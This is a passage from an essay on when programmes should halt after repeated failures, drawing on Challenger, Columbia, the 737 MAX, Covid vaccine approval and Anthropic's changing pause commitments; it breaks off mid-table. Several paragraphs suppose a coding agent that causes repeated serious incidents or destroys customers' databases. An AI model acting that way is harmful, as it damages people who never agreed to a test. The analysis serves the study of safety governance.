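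In July, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. By Marshall's definition, this barred further launches until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not occur on the next flight. The constraint was close to a complete stop condition, with a trigger, a decision-maker and a restart condition.

Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. He told the commission that a constraint required him to present the latest data at a review and show that the damage was within previous experience. The written definition was much stricter and required him to rule out a recurrence of the problem. On at least three of the six flights, gas again leaked past a ring at a nozzle joint or eroded one.

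His technical argument relied on a stronger leak test, which was supposed to show that the first ring could seal. But the test also blew holes in the putty that protected the rings, and hot gas could later pass through those holes. When Marshall raised the test pressure from 50 to 100 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with problems at the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56%. At 200 pounds, the share reached 88%.

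NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but the Rogers Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the O-ring constraint or its waivers. In December 1985, after Marshall asked for old problems to be closed, Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a repair. When the commission asked one of them, Brian Russell, why he had supported closure, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request. Staff still marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, and Challenger launched five days later with no open constraint on record.

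The pressure came mainly from the flight schedule. NASA had promised routine, economical access to space and had customers with satellites to launch. According to the Rogers Commission, NASA was projecting 24 flights a year by 1990, although nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. It had scheduled 15 for 1986, and its two simulators could train crews for at most 12 to 15 flights a year. Thiokol's engineers expected some permanent repairs to take several years, so a strict reading of the constraint could have grounded the shuttle for a long time.

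### Having to prove that a launch is unsafe

On the afternoon before the launch, forecasters predicted about 26°F for the next morning. On the coldest previous launch, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and inspectors had afterwards found jet-black soot between them. Rubber is stiff when cold, and in Thiokol's tests a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the joint opened, while one at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F, the ring had not regained contact when the testers stopped after ten minutes.

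That evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended on a conference call that NASA not launch below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no temperature limit for the joints and had flown 24 times without one. With a limit of 53°F, he said, NASA might not be able to launch until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Roger Boisjoly and another engineer argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerry Mason, then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

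Lund later told the Rogers Commission how his thinking had gone wrong. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Boisjoly described the same reversal. Hardy remembered an ordinary technical discussion, and nobody spoke up when another Marshall manager asked for final objections. But the burden of proof could shift without open pressure. Because the data were inconclusive, the decision depended on which side had to prove its case.

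Nobody could have proved that the boosters would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, told Boisjoly that five of the joints held that morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

The engineers did have better evidence than they used. On the call, people compared the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. They left out the flights without damage. Of the 20 launches at 66°F or above, three had damaged rings, while all four at 63°F or below did. If temperature made no difference and seven of the 24 flights were going to have damage, the chance that all four cold flights would be among them is

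(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21)

or about 1 in 300. This overstates the case somewhat, because the dividing line comes from the same data. It still wouldn't have proved that Challenger would explode, but it would have been a strong reason not to launch in weather almost 30 degrees colder than any before.

Mulloy's 24 successful flights were much weaker evidence of safety than he thought. By the rule of three, they were consistent with losing as many as one shuttle in every eight flights.

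Mulloy's complaint about a new limit on the eve of a launch was more reasonable. A limit first proposed when it would stop a launch will always look arbitrary, and it was fair to ask why it should be 53°F rather than 45°F. If NASA had set the limit the previous summer, Thiokol's engineers could have pointed to the forecast, and Mulloy would have needed a waiver.

The dispute also never reached anyone who might have decided differently. At about 11:30 that night, Mulloy warned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered that question settled at his own level.

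### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA grounded the shuttle for 32 months and redesigned the joints. The new joints worked, but NASA continued to treat repeated damage as normal after flights resumed.

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board established that the foam breached the heat protection on the front edge of the left wing. Hot gas entered the wing when Columbia returned on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

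The space shuttle's original specifications did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle. Foam had nevertheless fallen off on most flights, and it had come from the same part of the tank at least six times before. Each time, the shuttle landed safely and technicians repaired its tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers came to treat foam as a maintenance problem between flights rather than a threat to the safety of the flight. In October 2002, a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers ordered a study but did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, a label that would have required them to resolve it before the next launch. The shuttle flew twice more before the study was due, and Columbia was lost on the second of those flights.

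NASA had promised to deliver Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, by February 2004. It had no rival to beat this time, but its leaders wanted to show Congress and the White House that they could meet a deadline and stay within a budget. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the deadline an "artificial requirement". A long investigation of the foam would have put the deadline at risk.

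Managers reversed the burden of proof again while Columbia was in orbit. Engineers who had seen film of the foam strike wanted satellite pictures of the wing. Managers believed that foam couldn't do serious harm and wanted evidence that the pictures were needed, but only the pictures could have shown whether the wing had a hole in it. The investigation board later worked out a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home, so the delay may have lost a chance to save them.

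### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010, Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, the main competitor to Boeing's 737. The following summer, American Airlines, a longtime Boeing customer, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Within weeks, Boeing decided to fit the 737 with new engines instead of designing a new plane. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates that the nose is too high. To make the plane attractive to airlines, Boeing wanted 737 pilots to be able to switch to it without simulator training.

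A faulty sensor could set off MCAS repeatedly. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation, long enough to lose a real aircraft. Official guidance assumed pilots would respond in four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that the company told airlines or the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

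On 29 October 2018, a false activation of Boeing's software led to the crash of a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, which killed 189 people. The FAA issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. On 3 December, its staff estimated the risk if pilots had the reminder but Boeing never corrected the software. Even assuming that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly, they predicted more than 15 fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

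The FAA let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a correction, which it expected by July 2019. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019, a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

The FAA had accepted the risk only until July, and on its own figures that risk was small, although the estimate is often quoted as though the agency had accepted all 15 crashes. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Assuming steady deliveries, the fleet would have flown about 250 aircraft-years between the estimate and July, so the chance of another crash in that time was roughly 3%. A regulator could have considered that tolerable, though few passengers would have agreed.

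The estimate was the weaker part of the decision. The fleet had flown roughly 170 aircraft-years by the time of the Lion Air crash, so the observed crash rate was more than fifty times the predicted one. One crash is very little data, and the directive should have helped. But to rely on the prediction, the FAA had to believe that the directive, a written reminder, would make the aircraft dozens of times safer. At the observed rate, the fleet would have had one or two more crashes by July.

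Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) quotes the FAA's defence that it had used the estimate to validate the directive, and that a second assessment after the Ethiopian crash led it to ground the fleet. Stephen Dickson, who became head of the FAA after both crashes, told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. In later written answers, he acknowledged that it had known about the faulty sensor and the role of MCAS, and had already decided that Boeing must change the design.

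A review board in Seattle saw the estimate on 11 December, but the FAA would not tell the committee which senior officials had seen it, so nobody outside the agency knows who made the decision with knowledge of the estimate. An internal FAA review early in 2019 found that Boeing had complied with the regulations, so a stop condition based on compliance would not have been triggered. There is much stronger evidence that competition with Airbus influenced the design and the training than that it influenced the FAA that December. The committee's Democratic staff, who were highly critical of both Boeing and the FAA, wrote its report.

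### Whether the managers knew they were gambling

After years of studying the Challenger records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to doubt that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called what had happened the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design doesn't allow for, investigate it, conclude that the system can tolerate it, and fly again. The safe return seems to confirm their judgement, so they compare the next damage with the damage from the last flight instead of with what the design allows. After a few flights, they accept damage that would have alarmed them at the start, although nobody has broken a rule or made a decision that felt reckless.

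NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) summarises the conditions that Vaughan blamed, including pressure to produce, deference to hierarchy and a habit of following rules. Rule-following is a surprising item on that list, but the launch constraint may be an example of it. Mulloy said he dealt with the constraint by presenting data at reviews, and that procedure probably reassured the people who took part.

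The opposing view is that the managers understood the danger well enough and took a chance. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, reports the Rogers Commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, accused the FAA of having "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety on the 737 MAX.

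Much of the Challenger evidence supports Vaughan. Boisjoly himself had been comfortable with flights in normal weather because tests showed that the O-rings could seal in the first fraction of a second. Allan McDonald, the Thiokol manager at Cape Canaveral who argued against the launch, had seven weeks earlier signed the letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. Both men cared about the crew, and at least one of them was willing to anger his customer to protect it.

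But normalisation explains the years up to 1984 better than the last few months. By July 1985, Mulloy considered the damage serious enough for a formal constraint. That same month, Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that the same failure in another joint could kill the crew. Earlier that year, an 18-page analysis that highlighted the cold had been cut to one page that didn't mention temperature by the time it reached NASA's top-level review. The people who wrote the warnings were still noticing the damage. Those who weren't told of the danger could not have gambled on it, but some of the managers between these two groups knew enough to have stopped.

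The 737 MAX fits Vaughan's account less well. The FAA had no long run of lucky flights to get used to, and its staff had quantified the danger within five weeks of the first crash. Officials may have sincerely believed that pilots would cope, but an explicit forecast of deaths was available when they decided to let the plane keep flying.

The two explanations call for different remedies. Penalties can deter managers who knowingly gamble, but they have little effect on people who think they are being careful. It helps more against normalisation to write down the original limit, compare every new failure with that limit instead of the previous failure, and show the results to someone who hasn't watched them get worse. If the maker of the coding agent sets a limit of five serious incidents and then has seven, eight and nine in successive periods without a disaster, nine will start to look ordinary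 unless somebody still compares it with the original five.

### Escalation of commitment

People may also persist because stopping would mean admitting they were wrong to start. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and Barry Staw tested it in 1976 in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. He asked 240 business students to play a company's financial vice-president. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half read that somebody else had already chosen. Staw then told some students in each half that the chosen division had done well over the next five years, and the rest that it had done badly. All the students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

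Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail gave that division about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave between $8 million and $9.5 million. Personal responsibility for the failed choice led students to give more. A struggling division may need more money, which can be a sound reason to give it, but need can't explain the difference here because the students who had inherited the failed choice read the same figures and gave several million less.

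The students risked no money of their own, and nobody's life depended on their choices. The experiment can't show what Mulloy or anyone else was thinking. But his position was similar to the students', because each waiver was also a judgement about the earlier ones. If the seventh flight was too dangerous, the sixth probably had been too, and he had approved it. The same would be true of a manager who had released the coding agent and argued after the fourth and fifth incidents that it was safe. That is a good reason to give the decision about the sixth incident to somebody who took no part in the release.

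### What four disasters can prove

| Case | What kept going wrong | Existing limit | Who continued | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 1 | All three uncrewed tests | No agreed number of clean tests that is known | State commission | American lead, political anniversary |
| Challenger | Burned O-rings | Launch constraint, waived six times | Booster manager at Marshall, then Thiokol's managers | Promised flight rate |
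| Columbia | Foam strikes | No debris allowed to hit the shuttle | Shuttle managers | Fixed date for the space station |
| 737 MAX | False activations of MCAS | None that grounded the fleet automatically | FAA officials, not all identified | Rivalry with Airbus, mainly during design |

The cases in the table are famous because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often continuing after a failure leads to one. Suppose a hundred programmes waive a safety limit and four of them end in catastrophe. A historian who studies only those four will find a waiver every time, and would find the same thing if 10,000 other programmes had waived the limit without catastrophe. To learn how much waivers add to the risk, researchers would also need to study the waivers that ended well and the programmes that stopped. Thiokol and NASA made the same mistake when they looked only at the flights with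 damaged O-rings.

Most waivers also end well. Mulloy's first six did, and dozens of flights ended safely after foam fell from the tank. Few people investigate a successful launch, and history books seldom mention an engineer who warned about a part that then worked perfectly. As a result, nobody knows how many other constraints NASA's managers waived in those years, or how many of those waivers were justified.

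Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because investigators who know which part failed can pick out the memos about that part from thousands of others. Managers in 1985 received Boisjoly's warning, which is chilling to read now, along with warnings about many other components, some of which must have been mistaken. A rule that halted the shuttle whenever an engineer was seriously worried might have grounded it permanently.

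The four cases are also not fully independent. According to NASA's history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the two shuttle accidents. She may well have been right about both, but the Columbia case does not independently confirm her theory.

The comparisons within each programme are more reliable. The link between cold and damaged O-rings is based on all 24 flights, including the ones that went well, and the weakness of the FAA's forecast was visible before the second crash. The reversal of the burden of proof doesn't depend on the outcome either, because Thiokol's engineers had to prove before the launch that Challenger would fail.

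## Programmes that held to a limit, and one that gained by continuing

Challenger and the 737 MAX show how people persuade themselves to exceed a limit. The approval of Covid-19 vaccines in the United States in 2020 is a well-documented case of people keeping to one. President Trump wanted a vaccine before the November election, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates vaccines, did not shorten its safety checks.

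### Two conditions for a vaccine

The FDA published its first condition in June 2020, before the large American trials had begun. A vaccine had to prevent at least 50% of Covid cases, and the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 30%. Efficacy is

1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness with a placebo)

so if two equal groups have 50 and 100 cases, the efficacy is 50%. The requirement for the lower end stops a company from succeeding with a few lucky cases. For equal groups with a and b cases, the lower end is roughly

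1 − (a ÷ b) × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

With 50 and 100 cases, this comes to almost exactly 30%. With 5 and 10 cases, the efficacy is still 50%, but the lower end is −46%, so the vaccine might be making people ill.

The second condition concerned safety. The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked for a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, so at least half the participants had to be followed for that long. The FDA also wanted about five severe cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine didn't make the disease worse. If a vaccine had no effect, the chance that all five severe cases in a trial would be in the placebo group would be 1 in 32.

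*Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020), by Krause and Gruber of the FDA's vaccine office, explains the choice of two months. Harmful reactions to vaccines generally start within six weeks, and doctors need time to notice and investigate them. A full licence normally takes at least six months of safety data, and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for emergency use. Krause and Gruber considered two months the shortest defensible period during a pandemic.

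### Pressure to drop the two months

The two-month condition made a vaccine very unlikely before the election on 3 November. According to a later investigation of the White House's response by the House of Representatives' Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, the FDA had told manufacturers about the condition informally over the summer, while they were designing their trials, and sent the formal guidance to the White House in September. Mark Meadows, the president's chief of staff, and other officials objected to the two-month condition. On 23 September, Trump called the guidance "a political move" and said the White House might not approve it.

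On 6 October, the FDA published the two-month condition anyway, without asking the White House for approval. It put the condition in an appendix to *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020), a briefing paper for its outside advisers. Later that day, Meadows called the head of the FDA, Stephen Hahn, to say that the formal guidance could go out after all.

This account relies heavily on Hahn's own testimony, and PBS NewsHour's *House panel says Trump staffers pressured FDA to authorize unproven COVID-19 treatment* (2022) notes that Democrats led the panel. KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020) cites two unnamed administration officials who said nobody had blocked the guidance and it had simply gone through review. But Trump's public attacks on the guidance are undisputed.

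The manufacturers had meanwhile sided with the FDA. On 8 September, the heads of nine companies promised to apply for approval only after a large trial had shown their vaccine to be safe and effective. Pfizer's *COVID-19 Vaccine Maker Pledge* contains no penalty and doesn't mention two months. It refers to the requirements of "expert regulatory authorities such as FDA", so if the White House had forced the FDA to lower its standard, a company could have applied early without clearly breaking its word.

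Pfizer was the first to face the choice. *An Open Letter from Pfizer Chairman and CEO Albert Bourla* announced in October that the company would wait until its trial reached the safety milestone in the third week of November. The date followed from the trial's design. Participants received two doses three weeks apart, so half of them needed their first dose by about the end of August. Once those people had enrolled, Pfizer could not reach the two-month milestone any sooner.

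On 9 November, Pfizer (2020) announced its first efficacy result, from a trial with 43,538 participants. The vaccine had prevented more than 90% of cases. Of the 94 cases so far, at most eight can have been in the vaccinated group, so the lower end of the interval is about 80%. Pfizer still waited until 20 November to apply for authorisation. Britain authorised the vaccine on 2 December, and Meadows summoned Hahn to his office the same day. On 11 December, Trump demanded on Twitter that Hahn release the vaccines, and Meadows called Hahn and seemed to threaten his job. The FDA authorised the vaccine that day, but by then Pfizer had met both conditions and the outside advisers had held their public meeting.

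### Why the conditions held

The FDA's guidance wasn't legally binding, so the agency could have accepted less, but a waiver was unattractive for several other reasons. The number was widely known, and Hahn told the House panel that he had resisted changes partly because the press would report them and public confidence in the vaccines would fall. The companies needed the FDA's approval to be credible as well as quick, because a vaccine is of little use if people refuse it. According to FDA slides, the outside advisers also broadly agreed that the data should not fall below the October standard.

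Competition also did less damage than usual, because a company gained nothing by skipping the two months if the FDA would reject its application. In the race between two firms selling agents, a firm that halted alone lost its customers to the other, whereas neither vaccine company could sell until it met the same conditions. Russia had approved a vaccine in August, before a large trial, but it couldn't take Pfizer's American customers without the FDA's permission.

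Holding to the limit also caused fairly little delay. Pfizer applied eleven days after announcing its result. That result came on 9 November, too late for the election even without the two-month condition, though Pfizer might have had one earlier if it had not dropped a planned analysis at 32 cases. Some people may still have died because of the wait. Covid was killing about a thousand Americans a day when Pfizer announced its result and more than two thousand a day by the time of the authorisation. It is hard to know how many people an earlier start would have saved, because the first doses were scarce and took a couple of weeks to work.

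None of this shows what would have happened if the wait had been six months or a vaccine had prevented only 45% of cases. The efficacy floor was never a serious obstacle for the first American vaccines. It looked more demanding in 2021, when the German company CureVac reported 48% efficacy for its first vaccine and then withdrew its European application, but better vaccines were already available. The FDA later dropped the 50% figure. Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says* links to a report that updated guidance asked companies only to justify their efficacy results appropriately.

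### A trial stopped by one illness

The vaccine trials also had rules for halting partway through. On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its trials worldwide because one British participant developed symptoms of transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. The news came out on 8 September, the day of the joint pledge. An independent committee and the British regulator examined the case, and the British trial resumed on 12 September. The American trial did not resume until 23 October, nearly seven weeks after the pause.

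A single unexplained illness is a very low trigger. In a trial with tens of thousands of people, somebody will probably fall seriously ill for reasons unrelated to the vaccine, so most of these pauses will be false stops. Researchers accept them because a halt of a few days does little harm, while a reaction to the vaccine could injure many more participants if the injections continued. A low trigger is much harder to accept if the halt lasts for months. AstraZeneca's American results arrived only in March 2021, when three other vaccines were already in use in the United States, and the company never received authorisation there.

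Even a perfect trial would have missed some dangers. If none of the roughly 22,000 people who received Pfizer's vaccine in the trial had a particular reaction, the rule of three says it could still affect 1 person in 7,000. The two months of follow-up catch reactions that start late, but don't help with very rare ones. Health officials therefore also need a way to stop a vaccine after its release, as they did in 1976.

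### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976, a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died of a type of influenza normally found in pigs. Tests suggested that the virus had infected about 200 others at the base. Health officials feared a repeat of 1918, when influenza killed about 675,000 Americans. On 24 March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and injections began on 1 October.

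The first scare came within two weeks, when three elderly people in Pittsburgh died shortly after their injections. Several states suspended vaccination. Investigators found no link to the vaccine. So many old people were receiving it that some were bound to die soon afterwards by coincidence. The states shortly resumed vaccinating.

In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported a case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC), which ran the campaign, looked for more cases and found several dozen. That many could have occurred without a vaccine, because the syndrome strikes one or two people in 100,000 every year, or roughly 45 to 90 in any six weeks among 40 million people. But the syndrome was more common among vaccinated people than among others, and this worried the CDC. It suspended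 the campaign on 16 December, after more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

Epidemiologists later counted 532 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome among people who had recently received the vaccine, and estimated that it had caused slightly less than one case per 100,000 people vaccinated. Swine flu never spread beyond Fort Dix.

Nobody had set a limit on side effects beforehand or decided what would make the campaign unnecessary. In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May describe a March meeting of the government's vaccine advisers at which Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what new evidence would change his colleagues' minds about vaccinating everybody. Nobody answered him, though one obvious answer would have been the absence of swine flu. If officials had agreed to store the vaccine unless the disease reappeared by October, they would probably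 have avoided nearly all the cases of paralysis, but they would have been slower to start vaccinating if an epidemic had come.

So the CDC stopped without a stop condition, and the officials who had promoted the campaign halted it themselves. The circumstances made this easier, so the case contradicts the lesson of Challenger less than it seems to. By December there was no epidemic, and even a tiny risk was too much for a vaccine with no apparent benefit. If the virus had been as deadly as in 1918, it would have killed about 650 people in every 100,000, and one additional case of paralysis would have been a small harm by comparison. A limit on side effects would therefore have needed two values, one for an epidemic and one for when there was none.

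### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On 13 April 2021, the CDC and the FDA recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine. Six women had developed rare blood clots along with low levels of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot, and one had died. Doctors had given about 6.8 million doses, so the known rate was below one in a million. Doctors also needed to learn about the condition quickly, because heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make it worse.

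Officials used the ten-day pause to look for more cases, and by 23 April they had found 15, all in women, after nearly 8 million doses. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the risk and let vaccination resume with a warning. No published number of cases had required the pause. Two other vaccines were available, and Johnson & Johnson's accounted for less than 5% of the doses given in the country, so the pause disrupted vaccination much less than stopping the whole campaign would have.

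People still disagree about how the pause affected trust. Critics argued that pausing over six cases made an excellent vaccine look dangerous and discouraged people who were already hesitant. In polls soon afterwards, fewer than half of Americans considered the Johnson & Johnson vaccine safe, compared with about seven in ten for its two rivals. Daily vaccinations also began to fall in mid-April. Defenders replied that most people who were eager to be vaccinated had already had their injections, and that hiding the clots would have done more damage once the news came out. The polls are good evidence that the pause hurt trust in this vaccine, but they can't show how much people would have trusted it without the pause.

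Later events make the pause look less like a false stop. More cases appeared. In December 2021 the CDC's advisers recommended the other vaccines instead of Johnson & Johnson's, and in May 2022 the FDA restricted its use to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another.

### Twelve failures of a spy satellite

A strict limit on failures can also end a programme worth continuing. In 1958, the CIA and the US Air Force began developing Corona, a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop its film back to Earth in a capsule. They hid it behind a supposedly scientific programme called Discoverer. Between February 1959 and June 1960, they launched twelve numbered flights and recovered no capsules. Some rockets never reached orbit, and on other flights the camera failed or the capsule came down in the wrong place.

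The thirteenth flight, in August 1960, carried no camera but returned a capsule. A week later, Discoverer 14 returned film covering more Soviet territory than all previous U-2 spy plane flights combined. The U-2 flights had ended in May, when the Soviet Union shot one of the planes down, so the United States had no other way to get such pictures. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles, far fewer than many Americans had feared.

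A rule that ended Corona after three failures would have stopped it in June 1959, before it had flown a camera. By the same calculation that limits what a clean record can prove, even the twelve failures were compatible with a satellite that worked one time in five. The United States needed the pictures badly enough for that success rate to be worth paying for.

Engineers also investigated each failure and changed what they thought had caused it. When the original film became brittle and broke in the vacuum of space, they switched to a polyester base. When the small rockets that steadied the capsule exploded, they replaced them with jets of cold gas. Progress was uneven, and the rocket failed again as late as the twelfth flight. But managers didn't accept the same damage on flight after flight, the way the space shuttle's managers did with its O-rings.

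Most importantly, the failures used up the programme's money and time but posed little risk to anyone else. Corona carried no astronauts, although four mice died on the third flight. The rockets could have endangered people near the launch site, and the programme had a strict stop condition for that risk. A safety officer could destroy any rocket that left its permitted path, and did so on the tenth flight. This limit applied to individual launches, and the programme as a whole could continue despite repeated failures.

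The same distinction helps with AI. If the coding agent fails twelve times in a sealed copy of a database, its maker loses computing time and may learn something. The maker has no reason to halt unless the failures show that the agent would be dangerous outside the copy. If the agent destroys twelve customers' databases, it harms other people, most of whom never agreed to take part in a test. The company has to be honest about which kind of failure it has, because a test system with a working connection to the internet isn't sealed. Uncrewed spaceflight tests can also harm people. In December 1966, a Soyuz rocket caught fire on the launch pad and exploded, killing at least one member of the ground crew. The Soviet engineers could have made further uncrewed flights with better protection for people on the ground, but the next spacecraft carried Komarov.

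Corona is famous because it worked, but the Air Force's Samos satellites, which had a similar purpose, produced little of value before the government cancelled them in the early 1960s. Even a programme that endangers nobody needs some limit, such as a fixed budget or a halt when an unexplained fault recurs.

### Who could stop, and for how long

| Case | Who could halt it | Limit known in advance | Length of the halt or wait |
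|---|---|---|---|
| Covid vaccine applications, 2020 | FDA | Yes, with numbers | 11 days for Pfizer, after its result |
| AstraZeneca trial, 2020 | Company, safety committee, regulators | A procedure, not a number | 6 days in Britain, nearly 7 weeks in the US |
| Swine flu campaign, 1976 | CDC and its superiors | No | The mass campaign never resumed |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | FDA and CDC | No | 10 days |

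In three of these cases, someone who didn't sell the product decided whether to continue. The swine flu campaign was the exception, and it stopped only when it no longer seemed to have a purpose. At Marshall, the manager who imposed the limit on the shuttle's boosters was also responsible for getting them ready to fly. Outside decision-makers can still be pressured, as Hahn was, but the FDA didn't lose revenue by making Pfizer wait.

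Publishing the limit in advance mattered most in 2020, when the pressure to continue was strongest. Officials paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine without a published number, but they had substitutes for it and nobody was demanding a result before an election. An AI developer with a single main product and a rival close behind faces a situation more like the one in 2020, so it has more need of a number that everyone already knows.

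The prospect of a quick restart probably made the two pauses for illness easier to order. AstraZeneca could stop for one patient because it had reason to expect an answer within days or weeks. Thiokol's engineers thought some permanent repairs to the shuttle's boosters would take years, so every halt looked like the end of the programme. The maker of the coding agent is more likely to stop if it arranges the outside test before the release, with testers already under contract and a date by which they must report.

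The common rule for competitors is harder to transfer to AI. The FDA promised manufacturers a "level playing field", and it could provide one because no company could sell a vaccine in the United States without its permission. This worked even though Russia followed a different rule. But a vaccine earns almost nothing before approval, whereas an AI developer can use an unreleased model to write its own software and train the next model, so much of the race would continue under a regulator that controlled only sales.

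## How AI developers' promises to stop have changed since 2023

In 2023, no agency could make an AI developer wait, so a few companies wrote their own conditions for stopping. At first, they simply promised to stop work if a model became dangerous before its safeguards were ready. The companies now publish longer policies and report more about their models. But Anthropic has withdrawn its promise to stop regardless of what its rivals do, and OpenAI has added a clause about competitors to its own promise.

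### Anthropic's pledge and its early revisions

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required safeguards for each level. If Anthropic's models outpaced its ability to provide those safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". In one kind of emergency, where an actor such as a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it, the company might loosen the restrictions after consulting governments.

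The pledge was still in place in May 2025, when Anthropic described version 2.2 as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under that version, if a model needed the third level of safeguards before they were ready, the company could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it would withdraw the model, replace it with a weaker one, and pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough. The policy specified the trigger, the scope and the restart condition, but the company itself decided whether each was met.

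Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy by then. The October 2024 version included a competitor clause in a footnote, sixteen months before the rewrite that drew wide attention to Anthropic's competitor clauses. If a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because it would be adding little to the overall risk. In return, it would acknowledge the danger from all AI systems, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

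Other revisions kept the pledge to pause but changed other parts of the promise. According to Anthropic's changelog, in October 2024 the company stopped prescribing many of the specific safeguards for the third level and instead described the result they should achieve. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to frequent tests at the expense of good ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below. In May it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people its third-level security had to keep out.

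Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For the last one, it argued that misuse by large numbers of users was a greater danger than theft by the few employees capable of it. That may be right, but the adjusted requirement took effect only eight days before Anthropic had to meet it, when it activated the third level for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic can't expect outsiders to assume that the deadline played no part.

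### Plans and recommendations

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic split its promises into two columns of a table. One lists what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other lists measures the whole industry should take to keep the risk of catastrophe low, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

For AI that can automate AI research, Anthropic's own plan differs greatly from the industry recommendation. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, central records of all its critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and published reports with an outside review. The industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth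 of RAND's five security levels. Failing to meet a standard of this kind would have been a reason to stop under Anthropic's old policy, but the new one allows the company to continue as long as it reports where it stands.

The rewrite also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that covers its released models and certain internal ones, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, most with dates. It calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to weaken goals simply because it has failed to meet them.

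If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by the risks that other developers create, its report must say so. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected the decision, and list what the company has done to encourage regulation.

### Three scenarios for a delay

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the promise to stop. The table sets out the appendix's three scenarios as of version 3.4 (July 2026). "Highly capable" means Anthropic has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automating AI research.

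| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises | When the promise ends |
|---|---|---|---|
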